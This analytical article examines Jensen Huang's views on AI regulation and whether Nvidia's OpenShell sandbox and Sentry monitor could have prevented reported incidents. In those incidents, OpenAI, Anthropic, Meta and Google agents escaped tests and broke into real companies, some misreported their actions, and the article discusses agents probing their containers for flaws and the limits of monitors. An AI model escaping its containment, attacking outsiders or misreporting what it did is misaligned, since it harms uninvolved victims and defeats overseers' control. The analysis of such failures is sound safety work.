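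Huang concluded that companies should build quickly and repair what goes wrong, but he told Klein, "If your product is not ready to ship, don't ship the product." He supported safety audits by outside firms, modeled on financial audits, and promised that Nvidia would close if it lost control of its technology.

Much of this holds whatever one thinks of the forecasts. A team building a container for an agent does much the same work whether it puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or at zero, and either way the container protects people from ordinary break-ins.

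### How much control engineers have

People may not control AI even if it has no will. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a small program he had written that copied itself from one computer to the next. It spread much faster than he intended and slowed thousands of machines to a halt. A language model is harder to predict, because nobody writes its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and engineers then have to test the model to learn what it will do.

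Huang himself allows that control can be lost, since his rule is that a company should close if it loses control. His phrase "completely in our control" is most plausible as a claim about people's decisions about whether and where to run a system and what it may access. The OpenAI break-out is evidence against the phrase as a claim about what a system will do once it is running.

His figure of 0 per cent is also hard to defend. He limited it to 2030, which makes it safer than his undated July remark that the end of humanity was nonsense. But he rejected Hinton's 10 per cent because no research supported it, and the published accounts of the CBS interview include no research supporting zero. Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows that he can be badly wrong about timing, but it is little evidence of whether people could control a much more capable system.

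Huang's commercial interest is another reason to check his claims. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 per cent on 14 September, when investors feared that AI companies would slow down. Hong pointed out that stronger security against rogue agents would also increase demand for Nvidia's chips, so the company could profit from caution too. Huang remarked that the cybersecurity industry talks about danger because it has products to launch, but Nvidia launched its own safety platform eighteen days later, so the same suspicion applies to Nvidia. This doesn't prove him wrong, but anyone who discounts other companies' warnings because they have products to sell should also discount his reassurance.

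### Actual and hypothetical harm

Huang wants lawmakers as well as engineers to deal with actual harm. He urged the G20 governments to write rules for real-world AI problems and avoid rules about "theoretical harms," according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms*. Lawmakers, like engineers, can learn from a real failure by asking what would have prevented it, but a rule against an imagined failure may ban something harmless and miss the fault that matters.

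Many of the dangers that worry safety researchers fall between actual harms, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and hypothetical ones, such as human extinction. For example, a lab's tests may show that its model can write working attack software before anyone has used it to cause harm. Similarly, a carmaker treats brake failure on a test track as a defect without waiting for a crash.

Huang would presumably agree, since Nvidia's verification teams look for faults before customers encounter them. Under his rule about unfinished products, companies should also act on harm that has not happened. So in engineering he accepts predictions based on tests. By the same standard, a government could act on a laboratory result before anyone was hurt, although his words to the G20 would rule this out if he meant them strictly.

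### Cars

In the 2023 interview, Huang pointed to how much safer passenger cars had become as their technology advanced, and he repeated the comparison at the G20 meeting. Early cars had weak brakes and no seat belts, and engineers made them safer by studying crashes and designing better parts. Some of the best inventions, such as electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, depend on sensors and computers that did not exist when the first cars were sold. If a country had stopped building cars in 1920 until they were safe, it would have found it very hard to learn how to make them safe.

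The improvement was as large as Huang suggests. Deaths on American roads fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles travelled in 1966 to about 1.1 in 2012. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies had saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, over half of them through seat belts.

But getting people to wear seat belts took laws as well as engineering. US rules required belts in new cars from 1968, yet in 1983 only about 14 per cent of Americans wore them. New York passed the first state law requiring people to buckle up in 1984, and other states followed. By 2012, about 86 per cent of Americans wore belts. The belt had changed little, so most of the increase came from laws, police enforcement and publicity.

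Carmakers began selling stability control in 1995, long before the US government required it in all new cars from the 2012 model year. The requirement brought it to buyers of cheaper cars. Nobody can neatly divide credit for the 600,000 lives saved between engineering and law, because safety devices have to be installed and used to save lives.

Huang has acknowledged that regulators have a role. In 2023 he expected NHTSA to judge AI in cars and aviation authorities to judge AI in planes, and he rejected only a "universal, galactic, planetary" system for all AI. According to TechRadar's *AI is nothing to be scared of*, he has also said that regulating AI will be no harder than regulating cars and planes. Read that way, the analogy supports fast development under regulators who can order a recall.

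The comparison fits general-purpose models less well because they belong to no single industry. The same model can draft a legal letter and write attack code, and a car regulator would examine neither. The analogy also depends on failures staying small. Engineers could learn from thousands of crashes a year because each one harmed few people.

### Web browsers

Huang told Fortune that in the early years of the consumer internet, clicking on a website could infect a PC with a virus. Browser makers solved the problem by isolating websites from the rest of the computer, and he thinks agents need the same isolation. He apparently made a similar comparison on CNBC, according to *Jensen Huang* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum user's summary of the interview.

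Most web pages contain small programs, so people who browse the web run code that strangers wrote. Early browsers ran with all of the user's permissions, so a malicious page that exploited a flaw in the browser could install a virus. In 2008 Google released Chrome, which handled pages in separate processes with very little access to the user's files. An attacker who exploited a flaw in one of these processes was still inside this "sandbox" and usually needed a second flaw to get out. In 2018 Google gave each site its own process, which made it much harder for a malicious page to read data from a bank's page in the next tab.

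Infections from merely visiting a website became rarer. Isolation was only one cause. In the same period, browser makers also began installing updates automatically and dropped insecure add-ons such as Flash. The history still supports Huang's case, because no law required the companies to make these changes and the web kept growing while they made them.

Unlike a web page, however, which can usually work without access to the user's files, an agent often needs that access to do its job. To arrange a business trip, for example, it has to read a calendar, send email and pay by credit card. A container that blocks all of these actions makes the agent useless, but one that permits them won't stop it from booking the wrong flight or emailing private plans to a stranger. Huang wants containers to prevent damage beyond what an agent is allowed to access, but the agent can still do damage within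 those limits. Engineers can reduce this risk with narrow permissions, passwords that expire and human approval for each payment, but every such check makes the agent less convenient.

A capable agent may also search its container for flaws that nobody told it about if they would help it reach its objective, whereas the code in a web page does what its author wrote. Browser makers still have to patch their sandboxes against human attackers, and the makers of agent containers will need to keep up with attackers that improve with each new model.

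### How fast companies should go

Huang seemed to change his mind about speed in September. In the 19 September article, Dina contrasted two of his remarks. Huang said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control, but he also told CBS that the industry should go as fast as it could, regardless of anyone else. Dina considered the CBS remark the opposite of pacing.

The dates make the change look larger than it was. Dina's headline places the first remark in August, but the article describes it alongside Huang's response to Trump's 14 September call. If Huang made both remarks at the summit, CBS released its excerpt only four days later.

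Huang also qualified the second remark. The headline of CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026) ends with "as fast as we can." In the fuller version that Hong quoted, Huang had just said that compromising safety "can't happen," and he ended the sentence about speed with "but not faster than we should."

All three remarks are consistent with the view that each company should go as fast as it can while it controls what it is building, and slow down or stop when it does not. On this reading, "irrespective of anyone else" means that a company should judge by the state of its own work rather than wait for an agreement with its rivals. Huang made much the same point to Klein. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026), he said, "These are companies with agency," and compared a lab with a carmaker that can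 decide not to sell a new car it knows is unsafe. His emphasis moved from stopping to speed, but the principle stayed the same.

The principle of going "not faster than we should" is vague, though, because someone has to decide how fast a company should go, and Huang leaves most of that decision to the company. Klein cited a letter in which more than 1,300 lab employees wrote that intense competition discourages each company from slowing down on its own. Huang answered that nobody is pushing the labs to ship untested products. He is right that a lab is free to wait, but if it waits six months, it may lose customers, staff and investors to one that does not. Huang pointed out that companies also have a reason not to rush, since they face civil and possibly criminal liability if they ship unsafe products. Liability works best as a deterrent when a court can trace the harm and the company can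 afford to pay for it.

Earlier in the interview, Klein had raised a harder case. OpenAI had not released the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a rule about shipping products could not have stopped them. Huang extended his rule to experiments. He said a lab should find the cause and fix it, but if labs had no way to contain their tests, "we have to shut the labs down." This is more drastic than anything Leo proposed on the plane. But Huang did not make clear who "we" are, and a lab has good reason not to announce that its experiments are beyond its control. The outside auditors he supports might discover it, but they would need legal power to close a lab.

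## Whether Huang has opposed all limits and regulation

The pope told reporters that Huang wanted "no limits placed and no government regulation." By adding "however", he implied that these views fit badly with offering guardrails. In his statements on AI rules between 2023 and December 2026, Huang never quite opposed all limits and regulation. But he came close thirteen days before the papal flight, which might explain Leo's impression.

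### "We don't need any new laws"

Huang spoke at Dreamforce on 15 September, on the same stage where Dario Amodei had earlier argued for slowing AI down. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," he said, according to *We don't need any new laws* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Ukrainian account of the talk, *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ* (Сизов, 2026), reports that he considered safety an engineering problem rather than a legal one and thought existing laws were enough to govern AI. He also expected market forces to stop companies from releasing unsafe products, and he left it to each company to pause if it felt out of control.

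Leo gave no source for his sentence, so it is unclear whether he had this remark in mind. The main difference is that Leo's sentence lacks the word "new." Huang was relying on existing law, so leaving out "new" makes his position sound more extreme than it was.

For frontier labs, though, the difference is smaller than it looks. *黄仁勋：AI安全无需新立法* (鲍奕龙, 2026), a report on the same talk, pointed out that the United States has no single federal AI law like the European Union's. Laws against fraud and hacking apply to AI companies too, but mostly after something has gone wrong. They do not require a lab to prove that it can contain a model before testing it.

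Some members of Congress wanted to add such powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to restrict, pause or shut them down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown if a system showed signs of a catastrophic loss of control. A group led by Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to pause work on "superintelligent" AI until the government finished writing rules for federal safety reviews.

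Taken literally, Huang's remark rejects both proposals. Yet in the interview Ezra Klein published eight days later, Huang said that "we" would have to shut down labs that could not contain their experiments. The Kill Switch Act would let a government department shut down at least the dangerous system. Huang evidently accepts that someone may have to stop a lab's work, but at Dreamforce he left that decision to the company.

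### Products and technology

Two days after Dreamforce, Huang attended a meeting on AI that King Charles III held at Dumfries House in Scotland. 陈玺宇 (2026) reported in *英国国王召集AI峰会* that the King asked whether people didn't need adequate means of control before it was too late.

Huang told journalists there that governments should not regulate AI as they regulate social media. He argued that social media is a product, while AI is a technology that products depend on, and that governments should regulate the products. Industries such as healthcare and transport already have their own rules. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought authorities should watch for uses of AI that go wrong and, "whenever new laws are needed," add them to the existing ones.

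Huang's position in Scotland is hard to reconcile with his blunt statement at Dreamforce, "We don't need any new laws," unless he meant that none were needed yet. The Scotland position fits his other statements better. In 2023 he expected road and aviation authorities to judge AI in cars and planes. At the G20 meeting on 2 September 2026 he asked ministers to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm," and The News International's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang urges G20 nations to avoid AI rules* (2026) adds that he favoured rules tailored to the technology's uses.

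At the G20, Gizmodo reported, he also said that companies should "take it upon themselves to develop the technology safely." Together, these remarks suggest that he wants governments to oversee how hospitals and carmakers use AI, and AI companies to oversee their own development of it.

The line between a product and a technology is less clear than Huang suggests. A chatbot is a product, but labs also sell direct access to the model behind it, and other companies build that model into their own products. If a thousand products contain the same faulty model, correcting the model is probably easier than inspecting every product.

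Product rules can also apply too late. Huang blamed AI's current security problems on products released too early, but OpenAI had not yet released the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Leo wants independent oversight of decisions about developing AI, and on this point the two men do disagree. Huang's principle allows the requirements that the EU's AI Act sets for uses such as hiring, but it would seem to rule out the Act's duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

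### State laws and a federal rule

At Nvidia's first conference in Washington, in October 2025, Huang argued that the United States had to adopt AI more aggressively than any other country, and warned that neither rules nor fear would achieve that. His statement that "We can't regulate our way out of this," which Gizmodo reported, was part of that argument, though it sounds like a rejection of regulation out of context.

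On 3 December 2025, Huang told reporters at the Capitol that separate AI rules in each state would bring the industry to a halt and that federal regulation was the wisest course. This is the clearest evidence against the pope's wording, because Huang was recommending a form of government regulation.

Huang's preference for a single federal rule is also weak evidence that he supports regulation, since he did not describe what the rule should require. California passed a law in 2025 that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A federal law could extend those duties to the whole country or cancel them without replacing them, so both supporters and opponents of regulation could prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones.

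### The White House meeting of 29 September

The day after the pope's remarks, Huang sat at Trump's right at a White House lunch for technology executives. The guests disagreed about how fast to develop AI. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Amodei and Elon Musk had wanted to let safety measures catch up, while Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had stressed each company's responsibility for its own products.

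Trump told reporters that he and a large group of AI company leaders had signed a voluntary accord that would include internal and external reviews of the technology. "They understand that they have to self-police," he said. Details were not immediately available. The same day, he promised never to "stifle" AI's growth and planned to rename it "super intelligence," according to *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

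The result was closer to Huang's position than to Amodei's. AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) describes Huang as one of Trump's advisers on AI. That shows he had access to the president but not that he wrote or proposed the accord.

The accord fits what Huang had told Klein a few days earlier, when he supported audits by outside firms. Such audits can limit a company if the auditors are competent and the company acts on their findings. But the accord is voluntary, and a company can leave it without breaking any law, so it falls short of what Leo asks for.

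### Limits on chip sales

Nvidia's best-known disputes with the US government are over export controls, which restrict who may buy advanced chips. Safety rules instead restrict how developers build, test or use AI, so someone could support one and oppose the other. Nvidia's record on exports is therefore weak evidence of Huang's views on AI safety rules, but it helps to test whether he opposes all government regulation.

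Huang has opposed a good deal of regulation. At the Computex trade show in 2025, he said, "Export control was a failure," and praised Trump for ending a Biden administration rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). That October, he complained that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero and said he could not imagine any policymaker thinking that was a good idea, according to Ma's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025).

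But Huang accepts some limits on chip exports. In CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of a talk at the Washington think tank on 3 December, he said that the United States should "of course" keep sensitive technology from its adversaries. He thought it should also compete for the Chinese market, because leaving would push China to build its own chips and then export them. His argument is about where to set the limits.

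Companies must file quarterly reports with Congress on their lobbying. The reports show how much a company spent and which bills it lobbied on, but the company does not have to state which side it took. Nvidia's public statements are therefore better evidence of its position.

Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and certain other countries. The company said that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones and that the bill would restrict competition. Huang thought the bill would hurt the country even more than the Biden rule. The Senate included the proposal in its version of that year's defence bill, but the final law left it out.

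Huang supports the bill's aim. At the think tank he said that American companies should get the best chips first, and a year later he told senators much the same. But he objected to writing this priority into law. On AI safety, too, he agrees with the goal but wants companies to decide how to reach it.

Tracking chips has led to a similar dispute. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check the location of exported advanced chips. That August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that chips should have no kill switches or back doors because hackers could exploit them. The bill required neither, so his objection did not fully apply to it. Nvidia has since developed its own tracking software.

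### The Senate hearing of 3 December

Huang discussed that software, called Fleet Intelligence, when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. The hearing was about chip exports, and senators from both parties questioned him about smuggling and about sales to the Singapore-based company Megaspeed. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, distinguished chip exports from "AI regulation generally," but also promised to fight for limits on AI development. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records her accusing Huang of putting national security at risk for profit.

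Exactly a year earlier, at the think tank, Huang had joked about reports of smuggling. He said an AI system weighs two tons and costs $3 million, and smugglers would need to fill a football field with them to run a data centre. "I really would love to see it," he said. But *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the committee that "regretfully" he did believe smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips. He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

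In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully. He listed a new chief compliance officer and a new board committee on export controls. He also conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and now thought that industry and government had to work together to stop it.

Huang had good reason to sound cooperative in front of angry senators, and in his statement he did not endorse a particular bill or address remote access to chips. Hendrix records that Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, opened the hearing by citing reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and called this unacceptable. Still, Huang's testimony is incompatible with a belief that governments should not regulate at all.

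The table lists his and Nvidia's main positions, with measures on AI itself before those on chip sales.

| Measure | What it would do | Huang's or Nvidia's stated position | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: state laws | Let each state set its own rules | Against; Huang prefers a federal rule | December 2025 |
| AI: rules on hypothetical harm | Act on dangers before they cause damage | Against; regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" | 2 September 2026 |
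| AI: new laws in general | Add to existing law | "We don't need any new laws" | 15 September 2026 |
| AI: rules for products | Regulate AI within industries such as healthcare and transport | In favour, with new laws where needed | 17 September 2026 |
| Chips: Biden's diffusion rule | Cap sales to most countries | Against; Huang welcomed its repeal | 2025 |
| Chips: GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority over China and some other countries | Against, though Huang supports the aim | September and December 2025 |
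| Chips: Chip Security Act | Require location checks on exported chips | Nvidia rejected kill switches and back doors, which the bill did not require | August 2025 |
| Chips: export controls in general | Keep advanced chips from adversaries | Accepts the principle and promises to comply, but has opposed several of the rules | December 2025 and December 2026 |

### How much of the pope's sentence stands

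If any restriction counts as a limit, Leo was wrong to say that Huang wants none, because Huang says that companies should hold back unsafe products, submit to outside audits and stop experiments they cannot contain. However, Leo spoke of limits "placed" on AI and also mentioned government regulation, so he may have meant limits that outsiders impose. In that sense, he was nearly right about how labs develop their models, which Huang would leave largely to the companies, but wrong about how other industries use those models, where Huang accepts binding rules.

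Leo's claim that Huang wants no government regulation is false as worded. Huang has backed regulators for particular industries, a federal rule in place of state ones and some export controls. A fair paraphrase would be that he sees no need for new AI laws at present and wants governments to regulate products, not the underlying technology. Leo was answering a question aloud on a plane, so a listener would not expect every qualification. But the omission matters to Huang because it makes him seem opposed to all rules when he has criticized only certain ones.

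Leo could have described Huang's position accurately and kept most of his point, since Huang offers guardrails to AI companies but sees no need for a law requiring them to use any.

That combination is consistent. A company that makes smoke alarms can oppose a law requiring one in every home, because its owner may expect most people to buy one anyway or may worry that the law will specify a design that soon becomes outdated. Huang gave a version of the first reason at Dreamforce, when he said that market forces were enough. His belief that safety improves as technology advances lends some support to the second. Either reason could be mistaken without making him a hypocrite. A law requiring companies to contain their agents might bring Nvidia more users for its safety platform, so a wish to promote that platform would not explain his opposition.

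But containment software restrains only the agents of companies that install it and keep it switched on. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by buying a container for OpenAI's agents. Market pressure may lead a careful lab to use containment software, but a lab that is short of money or behind its rivals has more reason to risk going without it, and outsiders may suffer much of the harm.

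Huang's testimony on smuggling suggests a reason for government oversight of AI labs, though he has not applied it to them. Fleet Intelligence may reveal that someone has moved a chip, but Nvidia cannot prosecute the smuggler, and Huang now says the company needs the government's help. Nvidia can likewise give a lab the means to contain its agents, but it has no authority to inspect a lab that declines them or to stop its experiments.

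## Whether Nvidia's software could have prevented the recent incidents

Huang bases his defence against the pope on what Nvidia has built, and told Fortune that the company's tools would have helped in past incidents. Justin Boitano, Nvidia's vice president of enterprise AI, had gone further on 28 September, saying that the new safety platform "could have stopped" the best known of them. The AI companies have disclosed enough about their agents for outsiders to check that claim, at least in outline.

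### What the agents did

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance to improve AI safety* (2026) cited reports that OpenAI had failed to detect them. According to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, when Hugging Face investigated the intrusion, closed AI tools blocked its forensic work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which helped it analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. ABC News' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models also breached the website of an Australian health department.

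Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company said it had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. The models broke into real systems, and one of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic blamed the faulty set-up only in part. It also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

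Meta and Google had similar incidents. CNN reported in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, that Meta had confirmed a break-in. A month later, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Google's model had entered three companies. In all these tests, the victims had no part in the experiment.

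On its developer blog, Nvidia (2026) attributed the break-outs to the agents' tools and time, their vague instructions and the wish to have them think "outside the box," rather than to any single new ability. It also noted that some agents had misreported what they did. This diagnosis suits Nvidia, which sells better containment. It also fits part of Anthropic's account, since someone at Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly. But Anthropic also found a fault in the models' conduct, which better containment would not correct.

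### How OpenShell and Sentry work

The Open Agent Safety Platform has two main parts. OpenShell confines an agent, and Sentry watches it from separate hardware.

Nvidia's *OpenShell* product page describes a "sandbox" for each agent that limits the files and networks it can reach. OpenShell enforces these limits in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program has to go through to open a file or a connection. The limits therefore still apply if the agent writes and runs new code or starts other programs. OpenShell denies access by default, and the operator grants whatever the task requires.

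A program called the supervisor runs outside the agent's workload and checks the agent's outgoing requests against the operator's policy. It can let an agent read from a service but not change anything there. It also holds the real passwords and inserts them only after a request passes the checks, so an agent that copied everything in its sandbox would still not have them.

The most unusual component is the policy prover, which uses formal logic to check the permissions themselves. The operator defines a boundary, and the prover either proves that a policy stays within it or finds an action that would cross it. For example, a hospital might decide that no agent may alter a patient's record. If a new policy let a scheduling agent do so indirectly through the booking system, the prover could show the staff that action before they approved the policy.

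Sentry runs on Nvidia's BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU), a chip that handles traffic in and out of a server. If Sentry ran on the same processor as the agent, an agent that took over the machine could switch Sentry off. In Nvidia's largest new systems, the DPU also sits on the only path between the agent's software and the language model. This is a good place to block an agent, because its software needs the model to choose each step and can do little without it. Boitano told reporters that Sentry could "quarantine a suspicious agent in milliseconds."

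Together the two parts resemble the isolation that made web browsers safer, with a second layer that browsers mostly lack.

### Open source, hardware and adoption

Nvidia released OpenShell under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code for free. Abinaya (2026), in *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners*, reported that it works best on Nvidia's own processors but can run on other hardware. ABC News wrote that developers can "extend" OpenShell to platforms from Arm and Intel, which suggests that it may need some work before it runs on them.

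Sentry is less open than OpenShell. In the opening of its press release, carried by Targeted News Service, Nvidia distinguishes Sentry from the open-source OpenShell software, and on its blog it presents the whole system as a reference design that others can build from. The only hardware Nvidia describes Sentry running on is BlueField, so a lab that uses other companies' hardware could adopt OpenShell's confinement but would need its own version of Sentry's independent monitor. This matters for Google, which runs much of its AI on chips it designs itself.

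Reports differ on how many organisations had adopted the platform at its launch. According to ABC News, Nvidia said that more than 100 were using it, including Microsoft, Perplexity, Accenture and JPMorgan Chase. Abinaya wrote that more than 100 backed it, among them energy providers, but a company can back a project without running agents in it. In a press release of 1 December, Nvidia named ten American adopters of OpenShell, including IBM, Palantir, CrowdStrike and Databricks. The ten did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, the companies whose tests went wrong, though the list was not exhaustive and a frontier lab may prefer its own containment software.

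Outsiders can read OpenShell's code, and some, including Cisco, have built tools for governing agents on top of it. But building on the platform is different from trying to break it. Nvidia cited no outside test when it said OpenShell could have stopped the Hugging Face breach, and no independent evaluation seems to have appeared by early December.

Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, called the platform a "step in the right direction" in an email quoted in *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (Chan and D'Innocenzio, 2026). He has long argued that traditional cybersecurity methods are necessary for controlling agents. But he also listed problems that those methods cannot yet solve, the first being "what is a good security policy to configure the system with?"

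### The audit, governance and standards work

Huang had also cited a framework for companies, as well as work on audit, governance and standards. Kahn does not name the projects, so matching them to Nvidia's published work takes some guessing.

The most likely candidate for the standards is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* also calls a framework. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched after the Hugging Face breach, are drafting it. On 4 August, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, asked for public comments on the proposal. Companies would report AI incidents and near misses confidentially. The organisers would inform those affected, look for safeguards that keep failing and publish advice based on their findings.

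Pilots in the United States have had a confidential reporting system since 1976, and it works partly because they can admit mistakes without being publicly named. A similar system could help AI labs learn from one another's failures. However, SAFE was still a draft when Nvidia described it, and its guidelines would not require any lab to report.

"Audit" and "governance" may refer to a research project called NOOA, which Nvidia says makes the behaviour of agents "easier to test, trace, audit and govern." They may instead refer to the company's Halos inspection lab, which Nvidia says certification bodies such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions recognise as part of their certification process. But the Halos work concerns robots, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. Nvidia also publishes Garak, a free program that checks language models for weaknesses such as data leaks before their release.

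On the day he replied to the pope, Huang was also promoting AI safety research in Britain. Nvidia will give the research US$250 million over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026).

All this supports Huang's claim that Nvidia helps the wider industry. His other claim, "We are doing as much as we can," is not literally true, and a lack of money is evidently not what limits the work. On the day it launched the safety platform, Nvidia announced that its board had added $150 billion to its share buyback programme, 600 times the British grant. However, no company spends everything it could on safety, and the grant does not include the cost of Nvidia's own engineers.

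### Whether it could have stopped the breach

Boitano began his claim about Hugging Face with "From what we know," and made it conditional on frontier labs having used the platform from an early stage when they tested their models. Huang made a weaker claim to Kahn, that Nvidia's tools would have helped. He also said, according to Nolan, that stronger containment and monitoring could have prevented all the incidents so far. That claim covers more incidents, but it is about good engineering from any supplier.

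The platform can stop a break-out only if the lab is using it for that test and has configured it correctly. Its controls must also cover the route the agent takes, and it must react before the agent does any damage.

Boitano's claim was conditional on the software being in use, which he assumed. In a press release of 1 June, Nvidia (2026) said that Microsoft was working with OpenShell and that Canonical and Red Hat were integrating it into their software. OpenShell therefore existed before the July breach, but Boitano's condition implies that the frontier labs were not using it to test their models. Nvidia introduced Sentry later, so nobody could have been running the full platform in July.

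Fernandes's question matters for configuration. Boitano said that with OpenShell developers can "formally verify an agent has enough authority to do its job and no more." According to the product page, the prover can establish only that an agent's permissions stay within the operator's boundary, but a person still has to decide how much authority the job requires. This is especially hard in a test of hacking skills, because the agent needs powerful tools for the test to measure anything.

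The controls must also cover every route out. A lab's tests depend on equipment and services that it may have set up for other purposes, and policy writers can overlook one of them. The prover checks only the permissions that its operators have modelled, so its proof does not cover a connection they left out.

Boitano's figure of milliseconds is for how fast Sentry can act once it has classified an agent as suspicious. Recognising the danger may take longer, since many steps in a break-in look ordinary on their own. Even so, Sentry might have helped most with detection. If OpenAI did fail to detect the agent, a separate monitor could have raised the alarm, and its records would not depend on the agent's own account of what it did.

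Small weaknesses in the four conditions add up. Suppose that each condition holds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All four then hold about 81 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so the platform would miss nearly one break-out in five. The 95 per cent is only an illustration, and the assumption of independence is doubtful, because a careless lab is likely to fail on several conditions at once. But overlap between failures could only move the 81 per cent figure to somewhere between 80 per cent, if no two failures ever coincide, and 95 per cent, if they always do.

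Low adoption would reduce the platform's effectiveness much more. If labs ran only half of their tests inside the platform and the other conditions stayed at 95 per cent, it would stop about 43 per cent of break-outs. No improvement in the software could raise that above 50 per cent.

Boitano's claim that the software could have prevented the incidents is therefore plausible, but the evidence doesn't show that it would have. A better test is possible because OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August. With OpenAI's help, independent researchers could rebuild the test environment without access to the real internet and run the agents in it with and without Nvidia's software. Until then, the claim is an informed opinion from the company that makes the product.

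### The four Anthropic cases

In Anthropic's tests, a configuration mistake connected the models to the internet. Whether OpenShell would have helped depends on the kind of mistake, and Anthropic's description is too general to identify it.

If the break-ins happened because somebody forgot to close a connection, OpenShell would probably have prevented them. It denies network access unless the operator grants it, so a forgotten setting leaves the connection closed. This is an advantage over a system in which safety depends on the operator remembering to close each connection.

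If the testers had instead granted network access on purpose, believing it led only to simulated targets, OpenShell would have enforced their mistaken policy. The prover could have helped only if the operators had separately defined a boundary that excluded the real internet. Sentry would have faced the same problem, because an agent attacking a computer is expected in a hacking test. To step in, it would have needed a way to distinguish real computers from simulated ones.

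Anthropic had also incorrectly told the models that they were in a simulation, and they gave too little weight to signs that they were not. A model that stopped and alerted its testers when it saw such signs would have limited the damage even with the connection open. Training a model to do this is alignment work, which Nvidia's platform does not attempt. This counts against Huang's suggestion to Fortune that containment and monitoring would have been enough in every case, but not against his general view, since he has named both alignment and containment as engineering problems.

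### "No incidents"

In the same interview, Huang said of cybersecurity incidents caused by AI, "We should not accept any of them." Nolan contrasted this with the view of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman had told Vanity Fair earlier in October that the world may have to accept "some bad things happening," including major hacks and scams, because people will do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm with AI.

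Huang's target of no incidents is unrealistic as a forecast. Even if containment stopped 99.9 per cent of attempted break-outs, a thousand independent attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Incidents could be ruled out only by not running agents at all, which Huang does not want.

Zero makes more sense as a goal. In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted the aim that nobody should be killed or seriously injured on the country's roads. People still die there, but far fewer than before, partly because engineers began to treat each death as a fault in the road system that they could correct. A lab that accepts some break-ins as normal has less reason to look for the cause of each one.

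Altman's argument also deals poorly with who is harmed. Even if AI does far more good than harm overall, Hugging Face did not agree to be harmed by OpenAI's experiment. A chemical plant cannot justify a leak into its neighbour's well by pointing to the usefulness of its products. But Altman is more candid than Huang about what will probably happen, and a society that expects some attacks can prepare for them.

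Each man's view suits his business. OpenAI's agents caused the best-known incident, so its chief executive benefits if the public tolerates a few incidents. Nvidia offers containment software and does not run a leading lab, so a strict standard burdens Huang less.

Huang and Altman are also talking about somewhat different things. Huang had in mind agents that escape their testers' control, while Altman's examples included people who misuse AI on purpose. Altman later warned on a Politico podcast of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from rival open-source models. Even if every lab contained its agents, as Huang wants, the harm Altman described could still happen.

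### What containment leaves out

Containment protects outsiders from the mistakes of operators who want to avoid harm, but it does little against operators who intend harm. A criminal who runs an agent to steal passwords has no reason to confine the agent, and even if they confined it, they could write a policy that permits the theft.

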